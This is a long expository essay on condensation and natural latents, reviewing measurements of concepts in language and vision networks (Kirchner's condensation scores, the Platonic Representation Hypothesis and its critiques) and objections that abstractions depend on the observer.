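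The flaw appears in a random string of bits in which 70 per cent are ones. The obvious condensation has one latent for the 70 per cent and a private latent for each bit. Given the bias, each bit contains an average of 0.88 bits of information, but the string for a private latent can't be shorter than one bit, so recording the bias doesn't shorten the description. The table gives the average reading for a string of 1,000 bits, ignoring the short string for the bias and the extra bits needed to keep the other strings apart.

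| Arrangement | To read all 1,000 bits | To read one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the answer, given the bias | 881 | 0.88 |
| One string per bit | 1,000 | 1 |
| One string per pair of bits | 905 | 1.81 |
| One string for everything | about 882 | about 882 |

So one must either drop the bias or put several bits in each string and do worse on small requests. Demski's notebooks for single coin tosses had the same problem. He considers grouping the tosses a flaw because it brings back ordinary compression's tendency to lump things together.

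Gillen credits Eisenstat with a possible remedy. The widest latent would assign a probability to every possible value of the others, and a value with probability p would add log2(1/p) bits to the score, whatever its written length. In the example, a one would add 0.51 bits and a zero 1.74, for an average of 0.88. Demski proposes much the same thing, using an alphabet whose symbols add different amounts to the score. The symbols' probabilities must add up to 1, so reducing the amount for one symbol increases it for others. This prevents anyone from making every symbol add almost nothing.

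Neither has worked this out in full. Gillen finds the probabilistic version cleaner but harder to apply to examples, and he is content to leave it out in most cases because useful concepts are usually much longer than one bit. The remedy is also still wasteful when someone asks for a single bit, because they must read the string that records the bias. The same is true of asking for one coin toss in the probabilistic version.

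## Measurements on trained neural networks and on brains

Unlike a hand-built model, a neural network trained on real text or photographs comes with no list of correct latents, so researchers have to extract candidate concepts from it and measure those. Kirchner has computed their condensation score, a quantity defined by the theory. Many others have measured how similar the internal states of pairs of networks are. These comparisons cover hundreds of networks, but the theorems describe a property other than similarity.

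### The condensation score of a language model

Eisenstat's theory defines a score but gives no procedure for finding latents that do well on it. In *Elementary condensation*, Kirchner took candidate latents from language models, networks that predict the next word of a text. As far as he knows, nobody had computed the score before.

Kirchner first trained a small language model on triples of words that share a topic, either animals or tools. A single weighted sum of the model's internal activations identified the topic with perfect accuracy. The activations don't specify each feature's scope, and using every word the model has read so far would give all features the same scope. He instead defined a feature's scope as the words with which it has mutual information. The topic's scope was then all three words, and the score showed no waste.

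Researchers who study the insides of networks often delete a feature and see which predictions get worse. Here, deleting the topic harms only the model's predictions of the second and third words, because it predicts the first word before it has read anything. Filing the topic under only those two words is the wasteful arrangement. Condensation requires knowing which words a concept is about, which mutual information shows, and deletion shows only where the model uses the concept.

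For the larger tests, Kirchner ran 50,000 short passages through a language model and recorded its activations at the last word. He extracted features using a sparse autoencoder and principal component analysis, with random directions as a control. A sparse autoencoder finds directions in the activations, only a few of which are active for any one passage. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the activations vary most. He turned each feature into a yes-or-no concept by choosing a cut-off, assigned each concept its scope, and kept the most informative concepts. He then counted how many bits these shared concepts saved compared with storing every word separately.

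| Data | What the words have in common | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sequences | Seven planted yes-or-no facts | Autoencoder best |
| Openings of children's stories | Stock phrases | Autoencoder best, then principal components |
| Five random words, then the first again | Which of 50 words came first | Principal components best |
| Random passages from the web | Nothing tied to word position | No method gains |
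| Templates filled in independently | Nothing | No method gains |
| Two-digit sums | A carry that the model can't compute | No method gains |

In the artificial sequences, one planted fact concerned all eight positions, two concerned four positions each, and four concerned two positions each. Each fact was true 15 per cent of the time. The autoencoder came 86 per cent of the way to the score of the true latents. It scored best when the cut-off made each concept true 15 per cent of the time, although Kirchner had not supplied that figure.

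The lead was smaller on the story openings from the TinyStories collection, but it held for both a small model and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The autoencoder's top feature was active for "once upon a time there was a", so it gave information about every word in the phrase. The top principal component only indicated whether the last word was a function word.

The task with the repeated word shows why the autoencoder doesn't always do best. A good condensation would have one latent, the identity of the first word, with positions 1 and 6 as its scope. Identifying one of 50 words takes 5.6 bits, and Kirchner allowed each method four yes-or-no concepts. The autoencoder used each of its four for a single word, such as "gym" or "pen", so all four are off 92 per cent of the time and together they carry only 0.56 bits. Each principal component was on for about a fifth of the words,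 and four independent concepts of that kind can carry up to 2.9 bits. With a pool of eight words, four single-word concepts would carry 2 of the 3 bits needed, and Kirchner found that the gap between the two methods narrowed with a pool of that size.

Kirchner's preferred interpretation is that the autoencoder had split one concept into 50 pieces with the same scope, a fault the score should penalise, though it might have won with 50 concepts. He expects the same pattern wherever autoencoders are known to split features. The result also counters the suspicion that the score is circular, which arises because he used mutual information to assign scopes and the score rewards features that many words share. The autoencoder's features had at least as much mutual information with the words as the principal components did, but they still scored lower.

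On random web passages, every method came within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately. The test may have missed shared concepts in ordinary text because Kirchner's given variables were word positions, and in a random passage the word "France" is as likely to come third as ninth. Position is informative in story openings, which have stock phrases in fixed places. He suggests using grammatical units such as noun phrases as the variables instead, which might also limit the number of scopes to check.

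The experiments rank methods of extracting features. They don't test the objectivity theorem, because Kirchner didn't check whether two sets of latents that both score well determine each other. He calls this the biggest gap in his work and proposes training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their concepts. This would be a useful start, but both autoencoders would describe the same network. Evidence about different minds would have to come from separately trained networks whose latents condense the same passages well.

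Nobody seems to have published a measurement of a natural latent. To make one, a researcher could divide photographs into left and right halves, pick a variable inside a vision network, and estimate its redundancy and mediation errors. The redundancy error reflects how poorly each half alone determines the variable, and can be estimated by training a separate predictor on each half. The mediation error reflects how much connection between the halves remains once the variable is known. It is harder to estimate, because failing to find a leftover connection doesn't prove that there is none. The network's activations taken together won't work as the variable, because they may well contain almost the whole picture. They would then account for every connection between the halves, but neither half alone would be enough to recover them.

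### Networks that agree about neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known comparison of networks. It proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, photographs and texts correspond to the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality that produces them.

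Huh and colleagues' measure uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs. Inputs that the network treats as similar get nearby embeddings. The researchers took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision network, and for its caption, the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The score is the average fraction of items that appear on both lists, counting an image and its caption as the same item. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.01 for unrelated lists.

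Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. But the highest agreement score between language and vision was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

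They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a single task, larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised learner that learns to tell pairs of events that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The similarity it assigns to two events approaches their pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than they would if they were independent. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, a learner that sees only images and one that reads only captions learn the same similarities.

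This resembles Wentworth's programme in that the shared structure comes from the events and not from the learner. However, it covers only relations between pairs, so the learner would find no connection between the staircase light and its two switches.

### What a score of 0.16 can mean

Suppose two networks sort the 1,024 pictures into the same 16 groups of 64, but arrange the pictures within each group independently. In each network, a picture's ten nearest neighbours are then ten of the 63 others in its group, so the expected score is 10/63, or 0.16. Identifying one of the 1,024 pictures takes 10 bits, and the networks agree only on the 4 bits that identify its group.

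The two networks would score much lower on a larger collection. With 15 million pictures, each group would hold nearly a million, and the networks' lists of ten nearest neighbours would almost never overlap. If the lists instead held the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the score would stay at 0.16.

Real networks behave much like this. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with DINOv2, a vision network, and OpenLlama, a language model. The score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million, but it held steady when they increased the number of neighbours along with the number of candidates. The score fell much less for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance and above what the 16 groups would give, although the remaining matches were mostly near-duplicates that the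 filter had missed.

In a large collection, the vision network may match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Both matches are reasonable. Short captions leave out a lot, so Koepke and colleagues also tried captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a standard set sorted into classes. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they compared how the networks ordered all the distances between items, agreement between language and vision networks was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between two vision networks. They conclude that the networks share coarse categories but organise the detail differently. This conclusion is slightly too neat for their figures, because within single classes the agreement reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level for two vision networks.

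The trend towards better agreement has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and checked whether the line relating ability to agreement in the 2024 models predicted the newer models' agreement scores. It partly did when they measured ability by next-word prediction or common-sense completion. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted worse than guessing the newer models' average score for each of them.

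Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks are no more alike. If embeddings have thousands of dimensions and there are only 1,024 samples, even unrelated embeddings will appear to vary together. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

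To correct for this, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They rescale the scores so that the score only one shuffle in twenty exceeds becomes zero. If that score is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.07. Across 204 pairs of language and vision networks, this correction lowered the correlation between the language model's ability and a common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the link between ability and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

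Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them. This is fair for collections of about a thousand items. In a set that small, though, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and the 16 groups would also agree at that scale.

### Similar geometry and translatable concepts

These scores measure whether two networks give a picture the same neighbours, while the theorems concern whether each network's latent determines the other's. Suppose Alice's network places 1,024 pictures along a line in one order, and Bob's places them in a thoroughly scrambled order. A picture's position in either order identifies it, so each network's latent determines the other's, but their neighbours coincide no more often than chance. The networks that share only 16 groups score far higher, although each leaves 6 bits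 of uncertainty about the other's arrangement.

The theory of natural latents predicts agreement only on information that an image and its caption both contain, and it permits any relabelling of that information, so a low score is not evidence against it. A high score is also not enough to establish that a particular concept in one network has a counterpart in the other.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating text embeddings from one model's space to another's. It uses a million embeddings from each model, computed from different passages, with no information about which embeddings correspond. The method trains a network to make the translated embeddings resemble the second model's own, preserve the distances between embeddings, and return each embedding to its starting point when it is translated back.

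Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the correct embedding was the closest to it among 8,192 candidates. For passages from the same source as the training data, the correct embedding was closest between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of models. Results on medical records varied much more. Translation from the model Granite to the model GTR succeeded 60 per cent of the time, but translation from GTR to a third model, E5, succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. Translation into CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, succeeded at most 35 per cent of the time.

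Some of the highest figures are high because the models share a foundation. GTE, Stella and E5 were all built on BERT, an older language model, and their embeddings matched 99 to 100 per cent of the time without translation. Models with different foundations provide stronger evidence, because their untranslated embeddings almost never matched but vec2vec usually matched them.

This shows that two spaces can have shapes similar enough to be aligned without paired examples. But the method translates whole embeddings, so it could succeed even where single concepts have no counterpart, as in Alice's and Bob's models of the two-digit display. Two embeddings that each preserve nearly everything about a passage would also determine each other, whatever concepts they used. It is surprising that the translation could be learned from unpaired examples, and the theorems don't address this.

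### Brains and human judgements

Testing human-compatibility, the claim that people's everyday concepts are the natural ones, requires comparing networks with people. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks and people judged the similarity of images in much the same way, even when the networks had trained on seemingly unrelated tasks. They also worked out distances between colours from how often the colours occur together, once in images and once in text. Both sets of distances roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception. But image classifiers trained on still photographs have tended to rely more on texture, and less on shape, than people do.

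Networks also resemble brains in that researchers can predict recorded brain activity from a network's activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes using this to test the Platonic hypothesis. If the factors thought to push models towards a common representation do so, and brains share that representation, each factor should also increase the agreement between models and brains.

Brains and language models are built very differently, so agreement between them is harder to attribute to similar architecture. But it could easily come from the data, because language models learn from text that human brains produced. A larger model might resemble a brain more just because it imitates human writing more closely, and the proposed test would then come out positive. Huh and colleagues cite work in which training data strongly affected how well networks matched brains.

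Gröger and colleagues describe two problems with the measurements. In some studies, the choice of similarity measure changed which network looked most like the brain. A prediction from thousands of activations may also fit the recordings without any deeper resemblance between the network and the brain.

### Other reasons why networks might agree

People chose what to photograph and what to mention in the captions, so two networks could agree about cars and dogs because of those choices, even if other minds had no tendency to form the same concepts. Koepke and colleagues say that one would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. The same six language models that disagreed with vision networks agreed almost perfectly with one another on how to order ImageNet captions within a class, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These models come from different families,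 but they are all language models and were given the same captions.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is compatible with this explanation. People may write about cars because cars are natural abstractions, in which case the networks would learn the world's structure through the text. But their agreement would then be mostly evidence about human concepts, and would add little evidence about what a mind without access to those concepts would learn.

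*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) shows that training methods also matter. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns to give similar embeddings to inputs that its trainers have paired, while keeping the embeddings as a whole spread out. Suppose the world has finitely many states, each with one image and one caption, and trainers pair the same states for an image network and a text network. Training the two networks is then the same mathematical problem, except that images represent the states in one case and captions in the other. If the solution is unique up to a rotation, the two networks' embeddings must agree up to a rotation.

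The proof is short because its assumption, that both networks are told the same thing about which states belong together, already contains most of the result. In real data, some pairs are better than others. Two captions of a scene by different people share only the scene, whereas two fragments of one caption also share its wording. The first kind of pair more closely resembles the conditions for a natural latent, since both captions reveal something about the scene and their wording is otherwise unrelated. Networks trained on fragments can use part of their embeddings to represent word choice, which no image contains.

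Balestriero and LeCun tested this by keeping the texts and the network the same and changing only the pairs. Pairs of captions for the same scene gave the best agreement with vision in nearly every comparison. On the test with 1,024 images, a text network with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while a language model more than 600 times its size scored 0.154. This is good evidence that data and architecture alone don't determine how closely networks agree. However, the gain is smaller than it sounds, because it comes from the same small collection that Koepke and colleagues criticised. In the earlier example, it would mean agreeing on about 19 groups instead of 16. The method also relied on people to decide which captions described the same scene.

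Tools for finding concepts can introduce agreement too. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) observes that most recent methods tacitly assume that a common hidden process generated all the data and that learning reverses it. Methods like the sparse autoencoder also assume that only a few hidden factors are active at a time. When researchers find matching features in two language models with such a tool, some of the match may come from the tool. The autoencoder shaped the features it found in Kirchner's repeated words, where it turned one 50-way choice into separate yes-or-no features.

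Even a perfect match between two networks' features would not show what those features represent. If wolves nearly always appear in snow in the training photographs, both networks may learn a feature that responds to wolves or to snowy backgrounds. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity measures based on how activations vary together can't resolve it, and recommends looking at how a network uses a representation in a task. For example, one could show both networks a wolf on a beach.

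### How to tell the explanations apart

Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, ran an experiment on artificial languages that used no human data. They generated sentences of 16 symbols from a hidden tree. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on for four levels. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols for the lower ones. To make a sentence and its translation, they generated the upper part of the tree once and then completed it separately in each language.

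That upper part, which a sentence shares with its translation, is an exact natural latent between the two. Each pair of symbols can come from only one parent, so a reader can recover the upper part from either sentence. Given the upper part, the two sentences are independent. If all choices are equally likely, every sentence contains 34 bits, divided as follows.

| Levels specific to each language | Bits shared with the translation | Bits specific to the sentence |
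|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 28 |

Doshi and colleagues trained separate networks on the two languages, which had no symbols in common. A sentence and its translation still had similar neighbours in the two networks, especially in the middle layers. The similarity increased when the languages shared more levels. This fits the theoretically best method of prediction, in which a network first infers the hidden upper levels from the words it has read and then works back down to the next word. A real language model, OLMo-3-7B, showed the same peak in its middle layers for English and Polish, though it is a single network trained on both.

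They also distinguish similar neighbourhoods from shared coordinates. When a single network learned both languages, it represented their common part along the same directions only if it had seen enough sentences that mixed the two. Similar neighbourhoods can therefore arise without any contact between the languages, but a detector built for a concept in one may still not work in the other.

This is the best evidence so far that hidden structure in the data can by itself make networks agree. It doesn't show that such structure explains the agreement between real networks. All the networks had the same architecture and training method, and the researchers planted the hidden tree. They also measured neighbourhoods instead of how much uncertainty remains about one network's latents once the other's are known.

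A fuller experiment would change one possible cause of the networks' agreement at a time and test whether they still agree. The result would depend on which explanation is correct.

| Change | If the world's structure is the cause | If human-made data are the cause | If similar learners are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace text and photographs with raw sensor readings | Agreement remains | Agreement falls | Agreement remains |
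| Use very different architectures and training methods | Agreement remains | Agreement remains | Agreement falls |
| Remove the shared structure from the sensor readings | Agreement falls | Agreement was already low | Agreement remains |

Weather would be a suitable subject. One network could learn from infrared satellite images and another, with a different design, from barometers and wind gauges on the ground. The researchers would then measure how much uncertainty each network's latents leave about the other's, and test whether both determine something like the position of a storm. As a control, they could train the same networks again after shuffling the dates separately for each gauge and each patch of the satellite image, which would preserve the readings from each place but destroy the weather systems that connect them. They would have to compare both sets of networks on the same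 unshuffled weather, since even an untrained network tends to give similar inputs similar embeddings. Agreement would be evidence of a shared concept learned from the weather only if it exceeded the agreement between the networks trained on shuffled records.

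## The objection that abstractions depend on the observer

A critic can accept that the two networks in the weather experiment agree and still deny that the weather alone determined their concepts. Someone would have to choose each network's instruments before it learned anything. Satellites and barometers both respond to storms, and the people who built them wanted to know about storms. On this view, how useful a summary is to an agent depends on what the agent can sense, what it wants and the scale at which it acts, so agents that differ enough in these respects will need different concepts, even in the same world.

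### A game with thirty-six pixels

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes nearly all agreement between minds to similarities in the minds. In one of its examples, two agents explore the same world with the same goals, but one has a colour camera and the other has a black-and-white camera. Only the first is likely to form the concept "blue".

The essay's main example is a game on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. An agent moves a cursor around the board and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, it scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can get a perfect score with a separate instruction for each pixel and no general concepts. If training penalised long programs, the winning program would probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". A second agent with the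 same camera and memory limit might instead score points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the four-by-four middle. It would have a use for "rim" and "middle" but not for the two halves.

Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis could exclude each example by adding a condition, limiting the hypothesis to agents with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. According to the essay, the hypothesis would then amount to little more than the claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

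The game is weaker evidence than it seems, because every round starts with random pixels. No pixel carries information about another, so the board's only natural latent is a constant, and the concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring rule. One reader pointed out that this changes if both agents play on the same board, because each then has to predict the other.

Suppose a coin toss decides which agent plays, and that agent finishes the board with a perfect score. The colours of 18 of the 36 pixels then depend on who played, with ten of these pixels on the upper part of the rim and eight in the lower part of the middle. Any one of them identifies the player, so the player's identity is an exact natural latent between the two halves of the board. Even an onlooker who cares about neither score therefore has a reason to learn both patterns. The agents' goals produced the patterns, but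 for the onlooker those goals are facts about the world.

### One molecule in a gas

Another critic put the objection to Wentworth using his favourite example, a gas. The pressure of a gas gives practically no information about where one particular molecule is, so someone who cared only about that molecule would seem to have no use for pressure.

Wentworth replied that even an observer who wants to predict a single molecule's later position can use only quantities like pressure, volume and temperature, because collisions soon destroy whatever an earlier measurement revealed about the molecule. For something even less predictable, such as a late digit of that position, the best summary is empty. No observer can keep information that the measurement never captured, though any observer can choose to discard more.

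This answers the point about goals but not the one about senses. The critic concluded that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can measure, and Wentworth agreed. For a gas, they depend on it only slightly, because collisions amplify errors so fast that even far more precise instruments could follow a molecule for only a tiny fraction of a second longer. But other systems don't destroy information so quickly, and in those, better senses could justify very different concepts.

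Wentworth also expects senses and goals to matter less as agents become more capable. People can't see infrared light, for example, but they built thermal cameras. He compares the agents' situation to a board game in which the players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, it makes sense to collect resources, information and general-purpose tools, so an agent has reason to learn many abstractions and get good at learning new ones. Wentworth thinks that if an AI developed a goal about some odd arrangement of molecules, he could probably understand the concept once he paid attention to it.

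One reader doubted this last step. A new concept may depend on many layers of other concepts, and a mind with limited time might never learn it. Two agents that could both use a concept may also have different occasions to use it, so they may not both learn it. The reader found Wentworth's expectation reasonable but wanted a quantitative argument for how far agents' concepts would converge, and the conversation ended without one.

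### From molecules to temperature

A more radical version of the objection holds that even the step from molecules to temperature involves a choice by the observer. Boltzmann defined entropy as the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what someone can see from outside. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such arrangements. To get a finite number, a physicist must divide the possibilities into cells and count the cells, which is called coarse-graining. Classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of the cells. In an isolated gas, entropy calculated from the exact probabilities of every arrangement never changes, and only the entropy of a coarser description increases.

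The size of the cells affects the entropy of a gas but not its temperature or pressure. Each of the N molecules has three coordinates for its position and three for its momentum, so halving the width of the cells in every direction multiplies their number by 2^(6N). This adds 6N bits to the entropy, whatever the energy and volume of the gas. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so adding the same number of bits at every energy leaves it unchanged. Pressure is unchanged for a similar reason.

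Which properties the observer can distinguish matters more. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with one isotope of a gas on one side and an equal amount of another isotope on the other, at the same temperature and pressure. When the partition is removed, an observer whose instruments can distinguish the isotopes finds that the entropy rises by one bit per molecule, and could have extracted work from the mixing with suitable membranes. An observer without such instruments sees no change. If neither knew in advance how much of each isotope was in the box, the proportion in the mixed gas is a natural latent between separate pockets of gas for the first observer. It isn't one for the second, whose observations contain no information about the proportion.

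The conditions for natural latents also involve a choice of coarse-graining, in this case how precisely to record the temperature. Suppose two separate pockets of a large body of air each measure about 40 cubic millimetres and contain 10^18 molecules. The motions of the molecules in either pocket are enough to determine the temperature to about one part in a billion.

| Precision of the recorded temperature | Main problem | Size of the error |
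|---|---|---|
| One part in a million | Leaves a connection between the pockets unexplained | About 8 bits |
| One part in a billion | One pocket doesn't quite determine the record | Under 2 bits |
| One part in a trillion | Contains digits that neither pocket reveals | About 12 bits |

The conditions therefore favour a particular precision only after someone has chosen the size of the pockets. If the pockets were a hundred times larger, the best precision would be ten times finer.

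Critics also point out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a thin gas it depends on how fast the molecules move, but light has a temperature too, and it contains no molecules. This counts in favour of temperature as a natural latent, because redundant information doesn't have to come from parts made of the same thing. In a hot oven, someone could estimate the temperature from either the air or the glow of the walls, and once they knew the temperature, measuring one would add almost nothing to what they knew about the other.

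The objection about scale is harder to answer. Rays of light are a good concept for designing spectacles, but ray theory predicts infinite brightness along the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool. Describing those lines up close requires the concept of a wave. Critics argue from such cases that physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, so more data need not lead every mind to the same concepts. The theory of natural latents doesn't rule this out. In the line of careful whisperers, the best latent was the whole message one step away but a single bit a thousand steps away.

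### Same predictions, different minds

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not refer to goals. It mainly requires that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the observations, X, which they can do even if their goals are opposed and their latents differ. But the theorem does not cover agents that have no reason to predict X, like the ones in the pixel game.

An agent with a black-and-white camera can miss a latent that an agent with a colour camera finds. Suppose a wall is equally likely to be blue or a green of the same brightness. Colour photographs of its left and right halves both reveal which it is, so the colour is an exact natural latent between them. Black-and-white photographs look the same in either case, so an agent that has only those can explain everything it sees with a constant, which lacks the one bit needed to identify the colour. The theorem guarantees agreement about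 shades of grey, which both agents can predict.

Observers with different sensors can still share an abstraction when several kinds of sensor pick up the same information. Suppose, as an idealisation, that a thunderstorm is an exact natural latent over four signs: lightning, thunder, radio static and a drop in air pressure. One observer has a camera and a radio, and another has a microphone and a barometer. Any one sign reveals the storm, and since all four are independent given the storm, so are any two of them. The storm is therefore a natural latent for each observer, even though they share no sensors.

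A reader of *Abstractions are not Natural* gave the example of Tadoma, a method that lets deafblind people follow speech by placing a hand on the speaker's face. Speech moves the face as well as the air, so it can be detected by touch as well as by hearing. Similarly, a black-and-white camera could distinguish blue from green with a prism, which sends the two colors to different places.

The argument works only for strong redundancy, in which every piece reveals the latent. If the latent can be recovered only from several pieces together, an observer who lacks one of them may see no sign of the latent. In the staircase example, someone who sees the light and one switch finds no connection between them.

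### Concepts that nobody uses

Whether a natural latent exists depends on the probabilities of X and on how X is divided into pieces. An agent can ignore the latent without changing either. The whitebark pine, for example, grows as an upright tree in mild places and as a sprawling shrub on exposed mountains. Someone who notices only shape will put the two forms in different categories, but if they also compare cones and genes, they will need the concept of the species to explain what the forms share. That concept was available to discover before anyone made the comparison.

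This reply defends the claim that the world has small summaries, but not the claim that different minds converge on them. Honeybees dance to tell one another where to find nectar. People learned what the dances mean, but only because some of them wanted to understand bees, and it took years. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a comparison with general relativity, which may be the correct way to think about gravity even if some intelligent agents never come to believe it.

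In the discussion of the essay, a defender of the hypothesis accepted part of this objection, agreeing that a narrow or weak agent will use only some of the natural abstractions. But the defender argued that a highly capable agent will use nearly all of them when it needs to, because any other way of reasoning correctly, such as simulating everything at the level of quantum physics, takes far too much computation. The defender added that if capable agents with different goals and constraints failed to converge on the same abstractions, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

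That is a real test if researchers can measure capability without relying on which concepts an agent uses. The defender also wrote that full generality requires being able to use nearly all the natural abstractions. If capability were defined this way, capable agents would necessarily share concepts and the test could never fail.

### Four tiles and seven natural latents

The same defender said that an environment has a definite, discrete list of natural abstractions, and that weaker agents use different subsets of it. For a fixed division of the world into pieces, the theorem supports the even stronger claim that any two exact natural latents over those pieces are the same up to relabelling. But dividing the world differently can change the list completely.

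A square has four tiles, each black or white, and the number of black tiles is always even. The eight possible patterns are equally likely. The two tiles in the top row match exactly when the two in the bottom row match. Once someone knows whether they match, the top row gives no further information about the bottom row. Whether the tiles in a row match is therefore an exact natural latent between the rows. Other ways of grouping the same four tiles have different natural latents.

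| How the square is divided | Natural latent |
|---|---|
| Top row and bottom row | Whether the tiles in a row match |
| Left column and right column | Whether the tiles in a column match |
| One diagonal and the other | Whether the tiles on a diagonal match |
| One tile and the remaining three | The colour of the single tile |

Suppose Alice divides the square into rows and Bob divides it into columns. They see the same tiles and make the same predictions, but their natural latents have no mutual information. Alice's latent can't serve as Bob's, because neither column reveals it and knowing it raises the information that the columns share from one bit to two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when Alice and Bob use the same pieces.

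The last row of the table covers four divisions, one for each tile, so there are seven ways to divide the square in two. Each has its own natural latent, and no two of the latents share any information. The list is discrete, but it grows quickly. There are about 34 billion ways to divide in two a board of 36 pixels with an even number of black ones, each with a different natural latent.

The critic who debated Wentworth considered averaging over observers to remove the dependence on them, so that a natural abstraction would be one that serves most observers well. Averaging doesn't help here, because each of the seven latents is natural for exactly one division. Any preference among the latents must come from a view about which observers are likely to exist.

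If a latent is natural in the strong sense over the smallest pieces, it remains natural however one groups them. This is because a group reveals at least as much about the latent as any of its members does, and if all the pieces are independent given the latent, so are the groups. For example, if four tiles always have the same colour, that colour is the natural latent however they are grouped.

Many everyday concepts don't meet this condition at the smallest scale. You can't tell from a single atom of a dog that it belongs to a dog. Wentworth acknowledges that strong redundancy is too strict for most ordinary concepts and that weak redundancy, which allows for the removal of only one piece at a time, is too lax. He wants a condition in between, perhaps that most random samples of 2 per cent of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. The obvious version fails because information can be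 hidden in combinations of atoms, much as it is in the tiles.

The observer also chooses the smallest pieces. Someone could describe four matching tiles by giving the colour of one and recording whether each of the others matches it. This description contains the same information, but the three records never vary, so no two pieces share any information and the only natural latent is a constant. Wentworth usually answers that the locality of physics favours the original tiles over such descriptions. This argument is reasonable for physical space, but it isn't part of the theorem, and it helps less when the pieces are words in a text or answers to a survey.

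### Why condensation starts from "given" variables

Eisenstat's terminology makes this choice explicit. In *Condensation*, Demski explains that Eisenstat calls his starting variables "given" instead of "observable" because they may be things that nobody observes directly but that a person already believes in. Even a list of direct observations would reflect some way of dividing up experience.

Demski writes in *Condensation and relevance* that both theories assume agents share a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and try to prove that the agents will then also share many abstract concepts. The agents only need to agree that the shared variables exist, and may still disagree about some questions concerning them.

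The critics are right about a good deal here, because the best way to organise the notes depends on what someone wants to know. For someone interested in the rows of the square, three one-bit notes condense it perfectly: whether the tiles in a row match, the colour of the top left tile and the colour of the bottom left tile. Each row contains two bits and can be worked out from two notes. The right-hand column also contains two bits, but working it out takes all three notes. Someone interested in columns would organise the notes differently, and Eisenstat's theorem doesn't establish how the two sets of notes must correspond.

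The theory still removes several other sources of disagreement. Gillen and Chiang point out that the way one divides a model of the world into parts often seems arbitrary, because it depends on the hypotheses one considers, their prior probabilities and the details of the implementation. If two people start with the same given variables and condense them well, those differences can't make their concepts very different. Kirchner summarises the result in *Elementary condensation* as, roughly, that there is a right answer to what the concepts in some data are. That summary is fair if the data include the list of questions. It also fits Eisenstat's preference for describing what agents have in common, which may include the list of questions.

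### Unique concepts and useful ones

Critics and defenders sometimes misunderstand each other because a concept can be useful to an agent even if not every good predictor must have it. In the random walk example from *Research directions in condensation*, Alice records the walker's position at step 500 and Bob records it at step 400. Both positions are good places to start describing the walk, and neither is the only correct one. Conversely, whether the tiles on a diagonal match is the unique natural latent for one division of the square, but few people would ever need to know it.

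The theorems establish that certain concepts are unique under stated conditions. Showing that capable agents will use those concepts would require connecting them to success at the agents' goals. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests trying to prove that an agent can do no better than chance at a goal unless the goal is expressed in natural abstractions. The gas example fits this proposal, because no detailed measurement helps someone predict where a particular molecule will be an hour from now.

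But the essay's own game is a counterexample to the general claim. The random board has no natural latent except a constant, yet the second agent gets a perfect score by using "rim" and "middle", because it can see and change every pixel. A theorem of this kind would therefore have to be limited to agents with so little information or control that they must rely on what many parts of the world have in common. People are limited in this way when they deal with molecules, but not when they deal with the furniture in a small room.

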